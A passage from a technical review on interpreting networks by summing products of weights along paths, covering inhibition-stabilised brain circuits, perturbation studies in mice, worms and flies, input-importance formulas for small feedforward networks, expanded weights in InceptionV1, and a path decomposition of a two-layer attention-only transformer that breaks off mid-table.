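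The spatial penalty makes the hidden weights easier to read. Sheeran and colleagues found that these weights concentrate into modules, with stronger connections between units that are close together. Relabelling the units is no longer arbitrary either, because swapping the positions of two units changes the penalty on their connections. The missing blocks in the networks of Sharma and colleagues therefore don't show that hidden weights are uninformative in every recurrent network.

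It is less clear how much a communicability term helps performance. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of recurrent network on three decision tasks, with 20 runs of each. Starting weights derived from recordings of mouse neurons improved accuracy most, and real neuron positions gave a further gain. Communicability had smaller effects that varied by task. None of the eleven used R-RNN's penalty, so the result is more relevant to path penalties in general than to R-RNN. Sharma and colleagues ask whether R-RNN would keep its advantage on natural, high-dimensional tasks, where the structure is less explicit than in their four modules.

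### Why not use the Jacobian?

Sharma and colleagues defend path sums as a measure of possible routes, mainly with brains in mind. They suggest comparing these routes in different networks could help predict responses to untested stimuli. They also expect the two measures to differ in the on–off task, where the Jacobian can be zero for a noisy step even though a route for that input exists.

In a linear network, the Jacobian for the input at step t is W_ih·W_hh^(L−t)·W_ho, the same matrix as the path sum for that step, so the faint blocks at odd k would appear in both. Any difference between the two has to come from nonlinear units. The Jacobian of an artificial network also takes little computation, and comparing it with the path sums on the trained multiplication networks would have been a stronger test, because the slopes in those networks change from one sequence to the next.

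The argument from brains is better, but it assumes that we know the strengths and signs of the connections. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, the researchers had measured how 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion pathways connect, but they didn't know the properties of single neurons and synapses. They estimated these by training a model with the fly's wiring to detect motion. The model's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. The wiring strongly constrained the estimates, but the researchers also needed to know the circuit's function.

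## Brain circuits in which feedback reverses a direct connection

Excitatory neurons raise the activity of the neurons they connect to, and inhibitory neurons lower it. In some circuits, extra input to a group of inhibitory neurons makes them less active rather than more, because feedback through the excitatory neurons outweighs the input. Tsodyks and colleagues derived this paradoxical effect mathematically in 1997, and Ozeki and colleagues used the same theory in 2009 to explain recordings from the visual cortex of cats.

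The effect is the hallmark of an inhibition-stabilised network. The excitatory neurons in such a network excite one another so strongly that their activity would grow uncontrollably if inhibition stayed constant. The circuit is stable only because inhibition rises and falls with excitation. The review *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* (2016) notes evidence that parts of the hippocampus and the cortex could work this way.

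### A circuit of two populations

The smallest example has one excitatory population, E, and one inhibitory population, I, with these direct weights:

| from \ to | E | I |
|---|---|---|
| **E** | +2 | +3 |
| **I** | −2 | −1 |

Let E and I also stand for changes in activity from a resting level, so that negative values mean less activity than before. Both populations leak activity with the same time constant τ, and I receives one unit of extra input:

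τ·dE/dt = −E + 2E − 2I

τ·dI/dt = −I + 3E − I + 1

When activity has settled, both left-hand sides are zero. The first equation then gives E = 2I, and substituting this into the second gives 4I + 1 = 0. So I = −0.25 and E = −0.5. The extra input has lowered the activity of the population that received it.

I rises at first, reaching about +0.23 after half a time constant. This suppresses E, which then excites both itself and I less. I returns to its resting level after about one time constant and settles below that level after some damped oscillation. In the settled state, I receives +1 from outside, 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 from E, and +0.25 because it inhibits itself less, for a total of −0.25. If an experimenter could hold E fixed, the direct effect of the same input would be to raise I by 0.5, but feedback through E reverses this effect.

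The connection from I to E also looks reversed. Its weight is −2, but the two populations end up changing in the same direction. E gains 0.5 from the weaker inhibition and loses 1 from its weaker self-excitation.

Whether I rises or falls depends on how strongly E excites itself. For units whose output rises one for one with their input, the general formula for an isolated circuit in *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses* (Wu and Miller, 2026) gives I's response as (1 − w)/D, where w is the weight from E to itself and D is positive if the circuit is stable. Here w = 2 and D = 4, so I falls by 0.25. If w were 0.5 instead, D would be 7 and I would rise by 0.07. *Control of Inhibition-Stabilized Oscillations in Wilson-Cowan Networks with Homeostatic Plasticity* (2025) shows the same reversal in a simulation, where stimulating the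 inhibitory population lowered its activity when w was 1.5 and raised it when w was 0.5.

### A total effect with no sum of paths

The total effect of −0.25 can't be found by adding up paths one length at a time. The unit of input to I contributes the following amounts to I over paths of each length:

| Hops | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +1 | −1 | −5 | −1 | +19 | +23 | −53 |
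| Running total | 1 | 0 | −5 | −6 | 13 | 36 | −17 |

The contributions keep growing, so the running total swings more and more widely and never approaches −0.25. The matrix (I − W)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, still has the right entry, and it describes the level at which activity settles. In the earlier three-unit example with a self-connection of 1.2, the inverse also existed when the series diverged, but a leaky network would have been unstable and would not have settled at the level given by the inverse.

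The two cases differ because stability and convergence are separate conditions. The eigenvalues of W are about 0.5 ± 1.94i. The path series needs their absolute value to be below 1, and it is 2. A leaky network with equal time constants needs only their real part to be below 1, and it is 0.5. (With unequal time constants, this circuit is stable as long as inhibition's is less than twice excitation's.)

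In a simulation, activity moves a fraction h of the way towards its new input at each step. With h = 1, the new input replaces the old activity completely, and the simulation reproduces the running totals in the table. With any h below 0.25, the activity settles at the correct values. A neuron that changes gradually can respond to the feedback before the first effect is complete, whereas the hop-by-hop sum completes each round of signals before starting the next.

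Damping makes the series converge, but in this circuit it also gives the wrong sign. With a factor γ per hop, the series converges only for γ below 0.5. In that range, the resolvent's entry from I to itself is positive, because it has the sign of 1 − 2γ. At γ = 0.4, which is 0.8 of the limit, as in the trained recurrent networks of Sharma and colleagues, the result is +0.16. The damping has reduced the self-excitation from 2 to 0.8, which weakens the cause of the paradoxical effect. This doesn't happen in every inhibition-stabilised network, since the undamped series converges in some.

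### Looking for the effect in the cortex

Experimenters can test for the paradoxical effect with optogenetics, making chosen neurons sensitive to light and then activating them with a laser. *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks* (2020) reports that weak stimulation of inhibitory cells lowered their firing rates, while strong stimulation raised them. The theory predicts this reversal because strong stimulation eventually suppresses the excitatory cells so far that they would be stable without responsive inhibition, and the paradoxical effect then disappears. The connections are the same at both laser intensities, so one cannot determine the sign of the response from fixed weights without knowing the operating point.

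*Assessing the Role of Inhibition in Stabilizing Neocortical Networks Requires Large-Scale Perturbation* (2017) points out that experiments usually stimulate only a fraction of the inhibitory population. The two-population example shows why this could hide the paradoxical effect. Suppose all inhibitory cells have the same average connections and the extra input reaches a fraction f of them. The feedback is then proportional to f, but each stimulated cell still receives the full unit of input, so its activity changes by 1 − 1.25f, which is negative only if f is above 0.8. With half of the cells stimulated, those cells rise by 0.375 and the others fall by 0.625. The inhibitory population as a whole still falls, but someone who recorded only the stimulated cells would see no paradoxical effect.

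Wu and Miller's own result concerns activity that leaves the excitatory population of one brain region, passes through other regions and returns. If Φ is the strength of this feedback, the response of the inhibitory population depends on 1 − w − Φ instead of 1 − w. A region with w = 0.8 is stable without responsive inhibition, but feedback of 0.4 gives 1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2. The response then becomes paradoxical, provided that the other regions are stable on their own and the whole network is stable. Negative feedback can remove the paradoxical response from a region that does need inhibition to be stable. A paradoxical response is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a region to be inhibition-stabilised, although researchers have commonly taken it as evidence that a region is.

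Their analysis can still use paths when the full series does not converge. They sum paths only through the other regions, where the series may converge, and treat the local circuit exactly. They can then sort the paths by sign. A path with an even number of inhibitory connections reinforces a change in E, and one with an odd number opposes it. These results come from mathematics and simulations with one excitatory and one inhibitory population per region, so they show what can happen in a brain but not how often it happens.

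### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) stimulated single excitatory neurons, rather than whole populations, in the primary visual cortex of awake mice and measured the effect on nearby neurons. Neurons in this area respond to features such as the orientation of an edge. Earlier studies had found that excitatory neurons with similar preferences connect to each other more often and more strongly. This like-to-like wiring suggests that a neuron should amplify others that share its preference.

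The mice watched faint drifting stripes while a laser made one targeted neuron fire about six extra spikes over roughly a quarter of a second. Chettih and Harvey measured how the activity of other neurons changed relative to trials in which they aimed the laser at sites without a light-sensitive cell. They left out pairs less than 25 micrometres apart, where the laser might have hit both neurons. They stimulated 518 neurons and measured 153,689 pairs.

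On average, stimulating an excitatory neuron suppressed the others. Neurons within about 70 micrometres tended to become more active, those around 110 micrometres away showed the strongest suppression, and beyond 300 micrometres the effects balanced out. At every distance examined, neurons with similar preferences suppressed each other more than neurons with different preferences did. When the stripes matched the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, the part of the population's response that encoded that orientation fell by about 2%.

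Chettih and Harvey estimate that stimulating one neuron typically changed another's activity by only about 2% of its normal variation from trial to trial. They repeated each measurement 150 to 200 times, but would have needed about 2,500 repeats for the signal from a single pair to equal the noise. The evidence is therefore strong for averages over thousands of pairs but weak for any given pair. The data on like-to-like wiring come from other experiments, often limited to neurons less than 50 micrometres apart, so these data don't allow a comparison of the weight and the total effect for the same two neurons.

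The two findings are compatible once inhibitory neurons are included. Suppose neuron A excites a similarly tuned neuron B with weight 0.1. A also excites 20 inhibitory neurons with weight 0.1 each, and each of these inhibits B with weight −0.1. The indirect effect on B is 20 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.2, so the total effect is −0.1. Suppose also that A has no direct connection to a differently tuned neuron C and reaches it through only five of the inhibitory neurons. The total effect on C is −0.05. A therefore suppresses B more than C, even though it excites B directly.

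*Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* (2021) gives a more realistic account of this kind. In its simulated network, connections to and from inhibitory neurons change with experience, so that groups of excitatory neurons come to share inhibitory partners with similar tuning. After this learning, stimulating one excitatory neuron, as in the mouse experiment, reduced the responses of similarly tuned neurons. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, also used network models to work out how such influence depends on connectivity, partly to reconcile conflicting experiments.

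Chettih and Harvey built their own models to explore what the suppression might be good for. Each pair of model neurons had a functional connection representing one neuron's total influence on the other, including all indirect paths. In one network, similarly tuned neurons suppressed each other most, while in the other, inhibition was equally strong overall but did not depend on tuning. The two networks responded alike to a single orientation. When shown stripes at 60° and 120° together, the first network reproduced its separate responses to each orientation, while the second mostly passed on its blurred input. This supports competition as a useful computation, but it can't show which connections produce the competition, because the models start from the influence rather than the wiring.

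Influence did show like-to-like excitation among the pairs whose activity was most strongly correlated. When Chettih and Harvey added excitatory links between the most similar neurons of the competition network, the network still separated the mixed stimuli, and its responses to noisy input became smoother and more consistent.

Later experiments suggest that the sign depends on how the circuit is driven. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) reports stimulating more than 1,000 groups of similarly tuned neurons in 15 mice, without any visual stimulus. The circuit either strengthened or suppressed matching activity in the surrounding neurons, depending on the size of the group. *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex*, a conference abstract, describes a circuit in ferrets that switches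 between amplification and competition depending on the visual input. Even a measured matrix of influences may thus hold only under the conditions of the measurement.

### A signal atlas of the worm

Researchers can compare influence with wiring neuron by neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans*, because they have a connectome, a map of nearly all the connections in its small nervous system. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated single neurons in the worm's head every 30 seconds while recording the activity of the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

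Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the second. This is a lower bound because the test left many pairs undecided. Directly wired pairs were more likely to be functionally connected than others, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between two neurons grew longer. But functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 hops apart, and a large fraction of directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected, meaning that there was positive evidence of no response.

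A direct connection could produce no response because it is weak or because other paths cancel its effect. To find out what the whole wiring diagram would predict, Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's nervous system and activated its neurons one by one. The simulation included paths of every length. Connection strengths came from the number of synapses (the contact points between neurons), and signs were estimated from gene expression. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall agreement was poor. The R² was below 0, so the predictions fit the measurements worse than giving every pair the same average response.

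Counting indirect paths was therefore not enough, at least with these estimated weights. It seemed to help with another task, in which Randi and colleagues tried to predict which neurons are active together without stimulation. Synapse counts alone did poorly, the simulation did better, and the measured signals did best. But the simulation also includes signs and realistic timing, which the synapse counts lack, so we can't attribute the improvement to indirect paths alone.

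### Indirect paths or missing connections?

Some of the worm's signals travel outside its wiring. Neurons can release substances such as neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. A sum over paths in the connectome misses these signals, no matter how long the paths are. Randi and colleagues tested for them in 18 mutant worms whose neurons have a defect in releasing these substances. A response that travels along ordinary synapses should still appear in these mutants.

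The neuron RID gave the clearest example. Its outgoing connections are few and weak, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would stay silent. The shortest paths to them have two or three hops and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants the responses were weaker or absent, and all three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. A search of the whole atlas found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and functionally non-connected in the mutants.

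This is good evidence that signals outside the synapses exist and act within seconds, but not that they cause most of the mismatch. The simulation matched the measurements better in the mutants than in ordinary worms, but the match was still poor. Fitting the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the data also improved the match without making it good. The mutation may exaggerate the role of the missing route, because removing neuropeptides could make some ordinary synapses less responsive. The experimental worms were also less active than wild ones and were immobilised during the recordings.

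In a later model of the same animal, the wiring explains more of the neural activity. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a 2024 preprint revised in 2026, describes a linear network with nonzero weights only where the worm has synapses. The researchers fitted these weights to recordings in which single neurons had been stimulated, then compared simulated stimulation with responses in animals not used for fitting. The model's agreement with the measured responses was 92% as strong as the responses' agreement with one another. The model also accounted for responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through several neurons. Networks with a shuffled wiring diagram performed much worse, and adding connections absent from the connectome did not improve the model.

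This is the best evidence from the worm for counting multi-hop paths, and the shuffled networks show that the success depends on the actual wiring. The contrast with the earlier simulation suggests that much of its failure came from wrong weights and dynamics. But fitted weights can hide a missing route. If a neuropeptide carries a signal from RID to another neuron, and a weak three-hop path also joins them, the fit can strengthen that path until it produces the observed response. A difference in a few dozen pairs would barely change an average over the whole network. The fitted model is therefore better evidence of how far synaptic paths can account for the responses overall, but the mutants are still more informative about how a particular signal travels.

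### An influence score for the fly

The fruit fly's connectome is far larger, and there is no comparable atlas of measured signals for it. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) explain in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the wiring specifies the paths by which neurons can affect one another, but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. They propose to estimate those strengths by combining stimulation experiments with a linear model.

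In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) computed a resolvent for the fly's brain and nerve cord, which together have about 160,000 neurons. They set each weight to the number of synapses in a connection divided by the receiving neuron's total, then rescaled the matrix so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.99. The resulting influence score is the logarithm of a neuron's settled response to constant input elsewhere, plus a constant. Direct connections usually scored much higher than indirect ones, but indirect connections are so numerous that many score in the same range. Among connections from sensory neurons, 149,139 indirect ones and 70,753 direct ones scored above the lowest quarter of the direct ones.

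Bates and colleagues found that their scores agreed closely with earlier measures of the number of hops between neurons. Those measures come from the same kind of wiring data, so the agreement confirms that the scores capture distance in the network but does not show that they predict activity. The researchers write that their scores are "no substitute for experiments".

The score also treats every connection as positive. In the two-population circuit, the same procedure would make the weights of −2 and −1 positive and rescale the matrix. Before the logarithm, one unit of input to I would then give responses of about +40 in both E and I, whereas the actual responses are −0.5 and −0.25. Bates and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that the signs of many fly connections are unknown and that inhibitory neurons can also drive behaviour by releasing others from inhibition. An unsigned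 score is reasonable for their main finding, that most groups of motor and other output neurons receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same body part, because that finding is about where the strong routes run. The score doesn't show whether a sensor excites or suppresses the muscles it reaches.

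## Feedforward networks whose weights are multiplied across layers

The fly's influence score ignores the signs of connections. Years earlier, ecologists, hydrologists and chemists who worked with small artificial networks had disagreed about whether to ignore signs. They trained feedforward networks with one hidden layer and wanted to know which inputs mattered most. No input in such a network connects directly to the output, so they multiplied the two weights along each path and combined the products. One common formula takes absolute values and another keeps the signs.

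### Ranking inputs by two-hop paths

Let w_ih be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v_h the weight from h to the output. The older formula, which G. David Garson proposed in 1991, computes each input's share of the absolute path strengths through each hidden unit. It then averages these shares over the H hidden units:

G_i = (1/H) · Σ_h ( |w_ih·v_h| / Σ_j |w_jh·v_h| )

The connection-weight formula, which Olden and Jackson published in 2002, adds up the path strengths with their signs:

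C_i = Σ_h w_ih·v_h

Suppose a network has three inputs and two hidden units, P and Q, with weights of +1 and +2 to the output.

| Input | Weight to P | Weight to Q | Path through P | Path through Q | Signed sum | Garson's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −2 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | 18.75% |
| 3 | +3 | −1 | +3 | −2 | +1 | 31.25% |

The two formulas rank the inputs in opposite orders, and which ranking is right depends on the hidden units. If the hidden units are linear, the signed sums are exact. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) shows that the sums then equal the coefficients of a linear regression. Input 1 has no effect in this case because its sum is zero. If P and Q are instead ReLU units without biases, and the other inputs are zero, a value x of input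 1 gives an output of ReLU(4x) + 2·ReLU(−2x) = 4|x|. The two paths from input 1 never cancel, because each is active for only one sign of x, so input 1 has the steepest effect of the three, as in Garson's ranking.

Testing such formulas requires data in which the researchers know each input's true importance. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used a real ecological dataset, for which the true importance was unknown. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data with relationships they had chosen. The rankings from signed sums had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's formula, then the most common in ecology, scored lowest.

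Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of most earlier comparisons and ran a new simulation. It gave the opposite result, with Garson's formula doing better than signed sums on every sample. Both results could be right if the simulated relationships differed, because signed sums suit an input that always moves the output in one direction, while the absolute values in Garson's formula suit an input whose direction of effect varies.

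Garson's formula has another weakness, which is unrelated to signs. The outgoing weight v_h appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the example, Q's outgoing weight could shrink from 2 to 0.001 without changing any of the shares. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, ran into this problem with a network that predicts how fast two enzymes remove a dye. One of its six hidden units has an outgoing weight of 12.8, and the other five have outgoing weights below 0.7 in size. A modified formula, which multiplies each share by |v_h|, changes the ranking:

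| Input | Garson | Modified Garson | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two enzymes | 20.9% | 55.0% | +28.0 |
| Substrate (the dye) | 52.3% | 37.8% | +10.2 |
| Product | 26.7% | 7.2% | −3.6 |

The signed sum for the substrate is positive, but when Ding and colleagues varied the inputs separately, the predicted rate fell as the substrate concentration rose. The hidden unit with the large outgoing weight may explain the discrepancy. It contributes +17.2 to the substrate's sum, and the other five together contribute −7.1. Over the scaled range of the inputs, the total signal into this unit runs from 1.2 to 8.8, where the usual S-shaped activation functions are mostly flat, so its weights probably overstate how much it responds.

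A signed sum can also be large for an input that the task doesn't require. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, generated a series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus noise. A network with just these three inputs and no hidden units learned weights of 0.315, −0.680 and −0.555. Another network, with the last 15 values as inputs and two hidden units, had nearly the same error (0.542 against 0.544), but its largest signed sums, about 3.5 each, were for the values 12 and 13 steps back. A linear network with such sums would have predicted much worse, so the nonlinear units must have weakened these paths.

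Kingston and colleagues dealt with the problem by retraining the network many times on shuffled targets, which have no real relationship to the inputs. They kept an input only if its signed sum exceeded 95% of the sums from the shuffled data. After several rounds, only the three correct inputs remained. The test filters out chance results but doesn't correct the sums.

Both formulas remain in use. *Interpretable Artificial Neural Network Models for Predicting Anti-Adalimumab Immune Complex* applies Garson's formula to a network for patients with Crohn's disease. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses signed products. It notes that these can be extended to several layers, but that there is no gold-standard method for ranking inputs.

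### Interactions between inputs

Garson's formula and the connection-weight formula both score each input separately. But if an output is x₁·x₂, the effect of x₁ depends on x₂, which separate scores can't describe. Statisticians say that inputs interact when their joint effect can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those inputs. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) searches for interactions in the weights of trained feedforward networks.

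Adding two signals doesn't create an interaction, so two inputs can interact only if their paths meet in a nonlinear unit before the output. Tsang and colleagues therefore examine each unit in the first hidden layer. They measure how strongly the inputs reach it and how strongly it could affect the output. For the second part they borrow Garson's absolute values and multiply them through all the later layers:

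z = |W₂| · |W₃| · … · |W_L| · |v|

Here W_k holds the weights from hidden layer k − 1 to hidden layer k, and v the weights to the output. The entry z_h adds up the absolute strengths of all paths from unit h to the output. Because a ReLU never has a slope above 1, the output's slope with respect to h cannot exceed z_h in size, whatever the input. The score for inputs i and j is then

Σ_h z_h · min(|w_ih|, |w_jh|).

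In the three-input network above, z is 1 for P and 2 for Q. The pair of inputs 1 and 3 scores 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, and the other two pairs score 3 each.

The minimum makes the score zero when one of the inputs doesn't reach the unit, and it prevents one very large weight from dominating. Tsang and colleagues compared it with five other averages, including the maximum and the arithmetic mean, and it found more true interactions than any of them. They also approximated a two-input ReLU unit with a quadratic. The coefficient of x₁·x₂ was nearly proportional to the smaller weight, with a factor that varies by at most 20%.

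Tests of the method used ten synthetic functions of ten inputs and networks with four hidden layers. The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a truly interacting pair scores higher than a non-interacting one. Reading the weights gave an average AUC of 0.92. Additive Groves, a method based on decision trees that tests each interaction separately, averaged 0.87, and three other methods averaged between 0.70 and 0.76. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights during training helped make them readable by suppressing unimportant paths.

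The scores also depend on how the individual network fits the data. Tsang and colleagues trained a second version with a small additional network for each input, meant to absorb effects that involve only that input. This raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one function but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another. In the second case, the additional networks had approximated a joint effect of three inputs with three separate curves, so the interaction was largely missing from the weights the method uses.

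Because the method ignores signs, it can also report an interaction that later layers remove. For example, if s = x₁ + x₂, then ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, which contains no interaction, but the score is 2. The score is also 2 for ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|, which does contain an interaction. Tsang and colleagues mention that interactions can cancel this way, but consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network. Partial cancellation would still inflate the score.

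### Expanded weights in an image classifier

In 2021, Voss and colleagues used signed products in a much larger network, the image classifier InceptionV1. InceptionV1 is convolutional, so each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. The weights from one unit to another form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. Researchers label units by layer and number, so mixed3b 208 is unit 208 of layer mixed3b. Layer mixed3b comes right after mixed3a, which comes right after conv2d2.

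To compute expanded weights, Voss and colleagues first remove each nonlinear operation or replace it with the closest linear one. They then take the gradient of a later unit with respect to the units of an earlier layer. In a linear model, this gradient is the same for every input and equals the sum of path strengths, so the result is the connection-weight formula extended to any number of layers. Using gradients also removes the need to know how the software stores the weights.

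Expanded weights are especially useful for skipping bottleneck layers, which have few units and reduce the computation needed for the large convolutions after them. Because these layers compress information, their units often respond to several unrelated things. Suppose one bottleneck unit computes fur + wheel and another computes fur − wheel. Neither represents anything recognisable, but a later unit that adds half of each computes fur alone. Its direct weights are 0.5 to each bottleneck unit, and its expanded weights are 1 for fur and 0 for wheel.

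Expanded weights can also show what a group of connections does together. The five units in mixed3a with the strongest weights to unit 208 in mixed3b all distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, shows that unit 208 responds to an absence of colour at the centre of its part of the image. The direct weights contain the same information, but the reader has to combine several spatial patterns at once to see it.

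*Curve Circuits* (2021) provides a stronger test of whether people can understand InceptionV1 from its weights. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then built a new network by hand on the same principles. The hand-built units responded to synthetic curves much as the original ones did, across a range of radii and orientations.

### Paths that are never active together

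Expanded weights fail for another group of units in InceptionV1, the boundary detectors. Some of their input comes from units in mixed3a that respond where a fine texture meets a coarse or blurred one, such as a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these mixed3a units, each with a preferred orientation. Fine-texture units in the previous layer excite each one on one side of the transition and inhibit it on the other, while coarse-texture units do the reverse.

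An object can have the finer texture on either side of its edge. The unit mixed3b 345, which detects vertical boundaries, accordingly receives strong excitation from detectors of both high-to-low and low-to-high transitions. A simplified version shows what this does to the expanded weights. Let h and l be the fine-texture and coarse-texture signals on the left of the boundary, and leave the right side blank. One detector computes ReLU(h − l), the other computes ReLU(l − h), and the boundary unit adds them:

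| h | l | ReLU(h − l) | ReLU(l − h) | Boundary unit | Linearised unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boundary unit computes |h − l|, so it responds to any difference between the two signals. Without the ReLUs, it computes (h − l) + (l − h), which is zero for every input. Replacing both ReLUs with the same smaller slope doesn't help, since the two terms still cancel.

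The path from h through the first detector has strength +1, and the path through the second has strength −1. The two detectors are never active at the same time, so these paths never cancel when the network runs. But in the example from Lim and colleagues, both paths could be active together, and a total of zero correctly described the network's response to small changes.

*Visualizing Weights* shows the same problem in the trained classifier. The unit conv2d2 89 strongly influences high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b 345, but this influence largely disappears from the expanded weights between the two units.

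*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that a model without its nonlinear steps is not a good approximation of the real one. It defends the simplified model as an indication of what would happen if the intermediate units were active, and treats positive and negative influences separately. For h, this separation would give +1 and −1 instead of 0, which at least shows that both paths exist. Adding the absolute values, as Tsang and colleagues do, gives 2, which is a valid upper bound on the slope but twice the largest slope the unit can have, because the sum counts both paths as active.

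### Gradients at actual inputs

Voss and colleagues suggest three remedies, which they leave for future work. One is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units. In the simplified boundary detector, this gradient is +1 for both h and l, so either signal can excite the unit. The maximum doesn't show how often that happens, and finding it in a large network would require a search over inputs.

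Another approach is to take the gradient at a particular example, keeping the nonlinear units in place. At h = 3 and l = 0, the gradient is +1 with respect to h and −1 with respect to l. At h = 0 and l = 3, the signs are reversed. Each gradient is correct for its own example, but neither alone would show that the unit detects transitions in both directions.

The remaining suggestion is to collect gradients from many examples and factor them into a few typical cases. Here that would give two cases, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which describe the unit better than any single number. However, the result depends on the choice of examples and would omit any case that doesn't appear in them.

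A simple average of the gradients over the examples would bring the problem back. If both kinds of transition are equally common, the average gradient for h is zero, just like the expanded weight. *NeuralSens* (2020) recommends computing derivatives over a dataset rather than using Garson's and Olden's formulas, because derivatives reflect the activation functions and the input values. Besides the mean, common summaries are the standard deviation and the mean square, which are both 1 in this example. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) warns that the mean square can still assign low importance to an input that matters greatly in only a few samples. An input with a slope of 5 in one sample out of 100 and zero elsewhere would score 0.25, while an input whose slope is always 1 would score 1.

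Even a gradient at one example can hide paths that cancel. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe a unit that detects kittens anywhere in an image. A pixel might fit a kitten at one location but not at another, so its overall effect on the unit is zero. The slides present guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass. This makes the supporting paths visible but discards inhibition that may be essential to the unit's response.

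Later methods still multiply weights but handle the nonlinear steps more carefully. *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* combines the weights with the input values of a single prediction. The virtual weights of transformers are also products of matrices, but layer normalization is the only nonlinear step between the two components, so the product doesn't combine paths that a ReLU would keep apart. Attribution graphs, which map how features in a language model affected one another during one prompt, resemble the gradient at a particular example. Some analyses of these graphs add up absolute path strengths, as Garson did, which prevents positive and negative paths from cancelling but can overstate an effect.

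## A two-layer attention-only transformer sorted by path length

The boundary detectors in InceptionV1 show how products of weights can mislead when ReLU units lie between the layers. Elhage and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training small transformers that have attention heads but no MLP layers. With the attention patterns held fixed, the output of such a model is an exact sum over paths. In their two-layer model, the longest paths contribute little. But some of its heads attend where they do because of an earlier head, and the sum over paths to the output doesn't show this.

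### Where a head looks and what it copies

At each token position, a head takes a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones. The weights form its attention pattern A, where A_ij is the share that position i takes from position j, and the shares for each position i add up to 1. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j, with W_OV = W_O·W_V.

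The value matrix W_V reads from the stream and the output matrix W_O writes back to it. Their product, the OV matrix, determines what the head copies from a token it attends to.

Two other matrices determine which positions the head attends to. The query matrix W_Q reads from the current position i, and the key matrix W_K reads from each position j that the head could attend to. The attention score for the pair is x_iᵀ·W_QK·x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

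Both products are fixed after training. One can combine them with the embedding W_E, which produces the token vectors, and the unembedding W_U, which produces the next-token scores. W_U·W_OV·W_E is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much full attention to one token raises the score of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries.

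### The output as a sum of paths

Layer 1 adds the outputs of its heads to the stream, and layer 2 does the same to the result. Multiplying this out works like (1 + b)(1 + a) = 1 + a + b + ba, where a stands for the heads in layer 1 and b for those in layer 2. The next-token scores at position i are the sum of three parts:

W_U·W_E·t_i

\+ Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U·W_OV^h·W_E·t_j

\+ Σ_h1,h2 Σ_j (A^h2·A^h1)_ij · W_U·W_OV^h2·W_OV^h1·W_E·t_j

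Here t_j is a vector with 1 for the token at position j and 0 for all others, h runs over the heads of both layers, and h1 and h2 run over the heads of layers 1 and 2. Elhage and colleagues typically used 12 heads per layer, which gives 169 terms:

| Path | Number of terms | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Token to output | 1 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| Token to head to output | 24 | How a token the head attends to changes the prediction |
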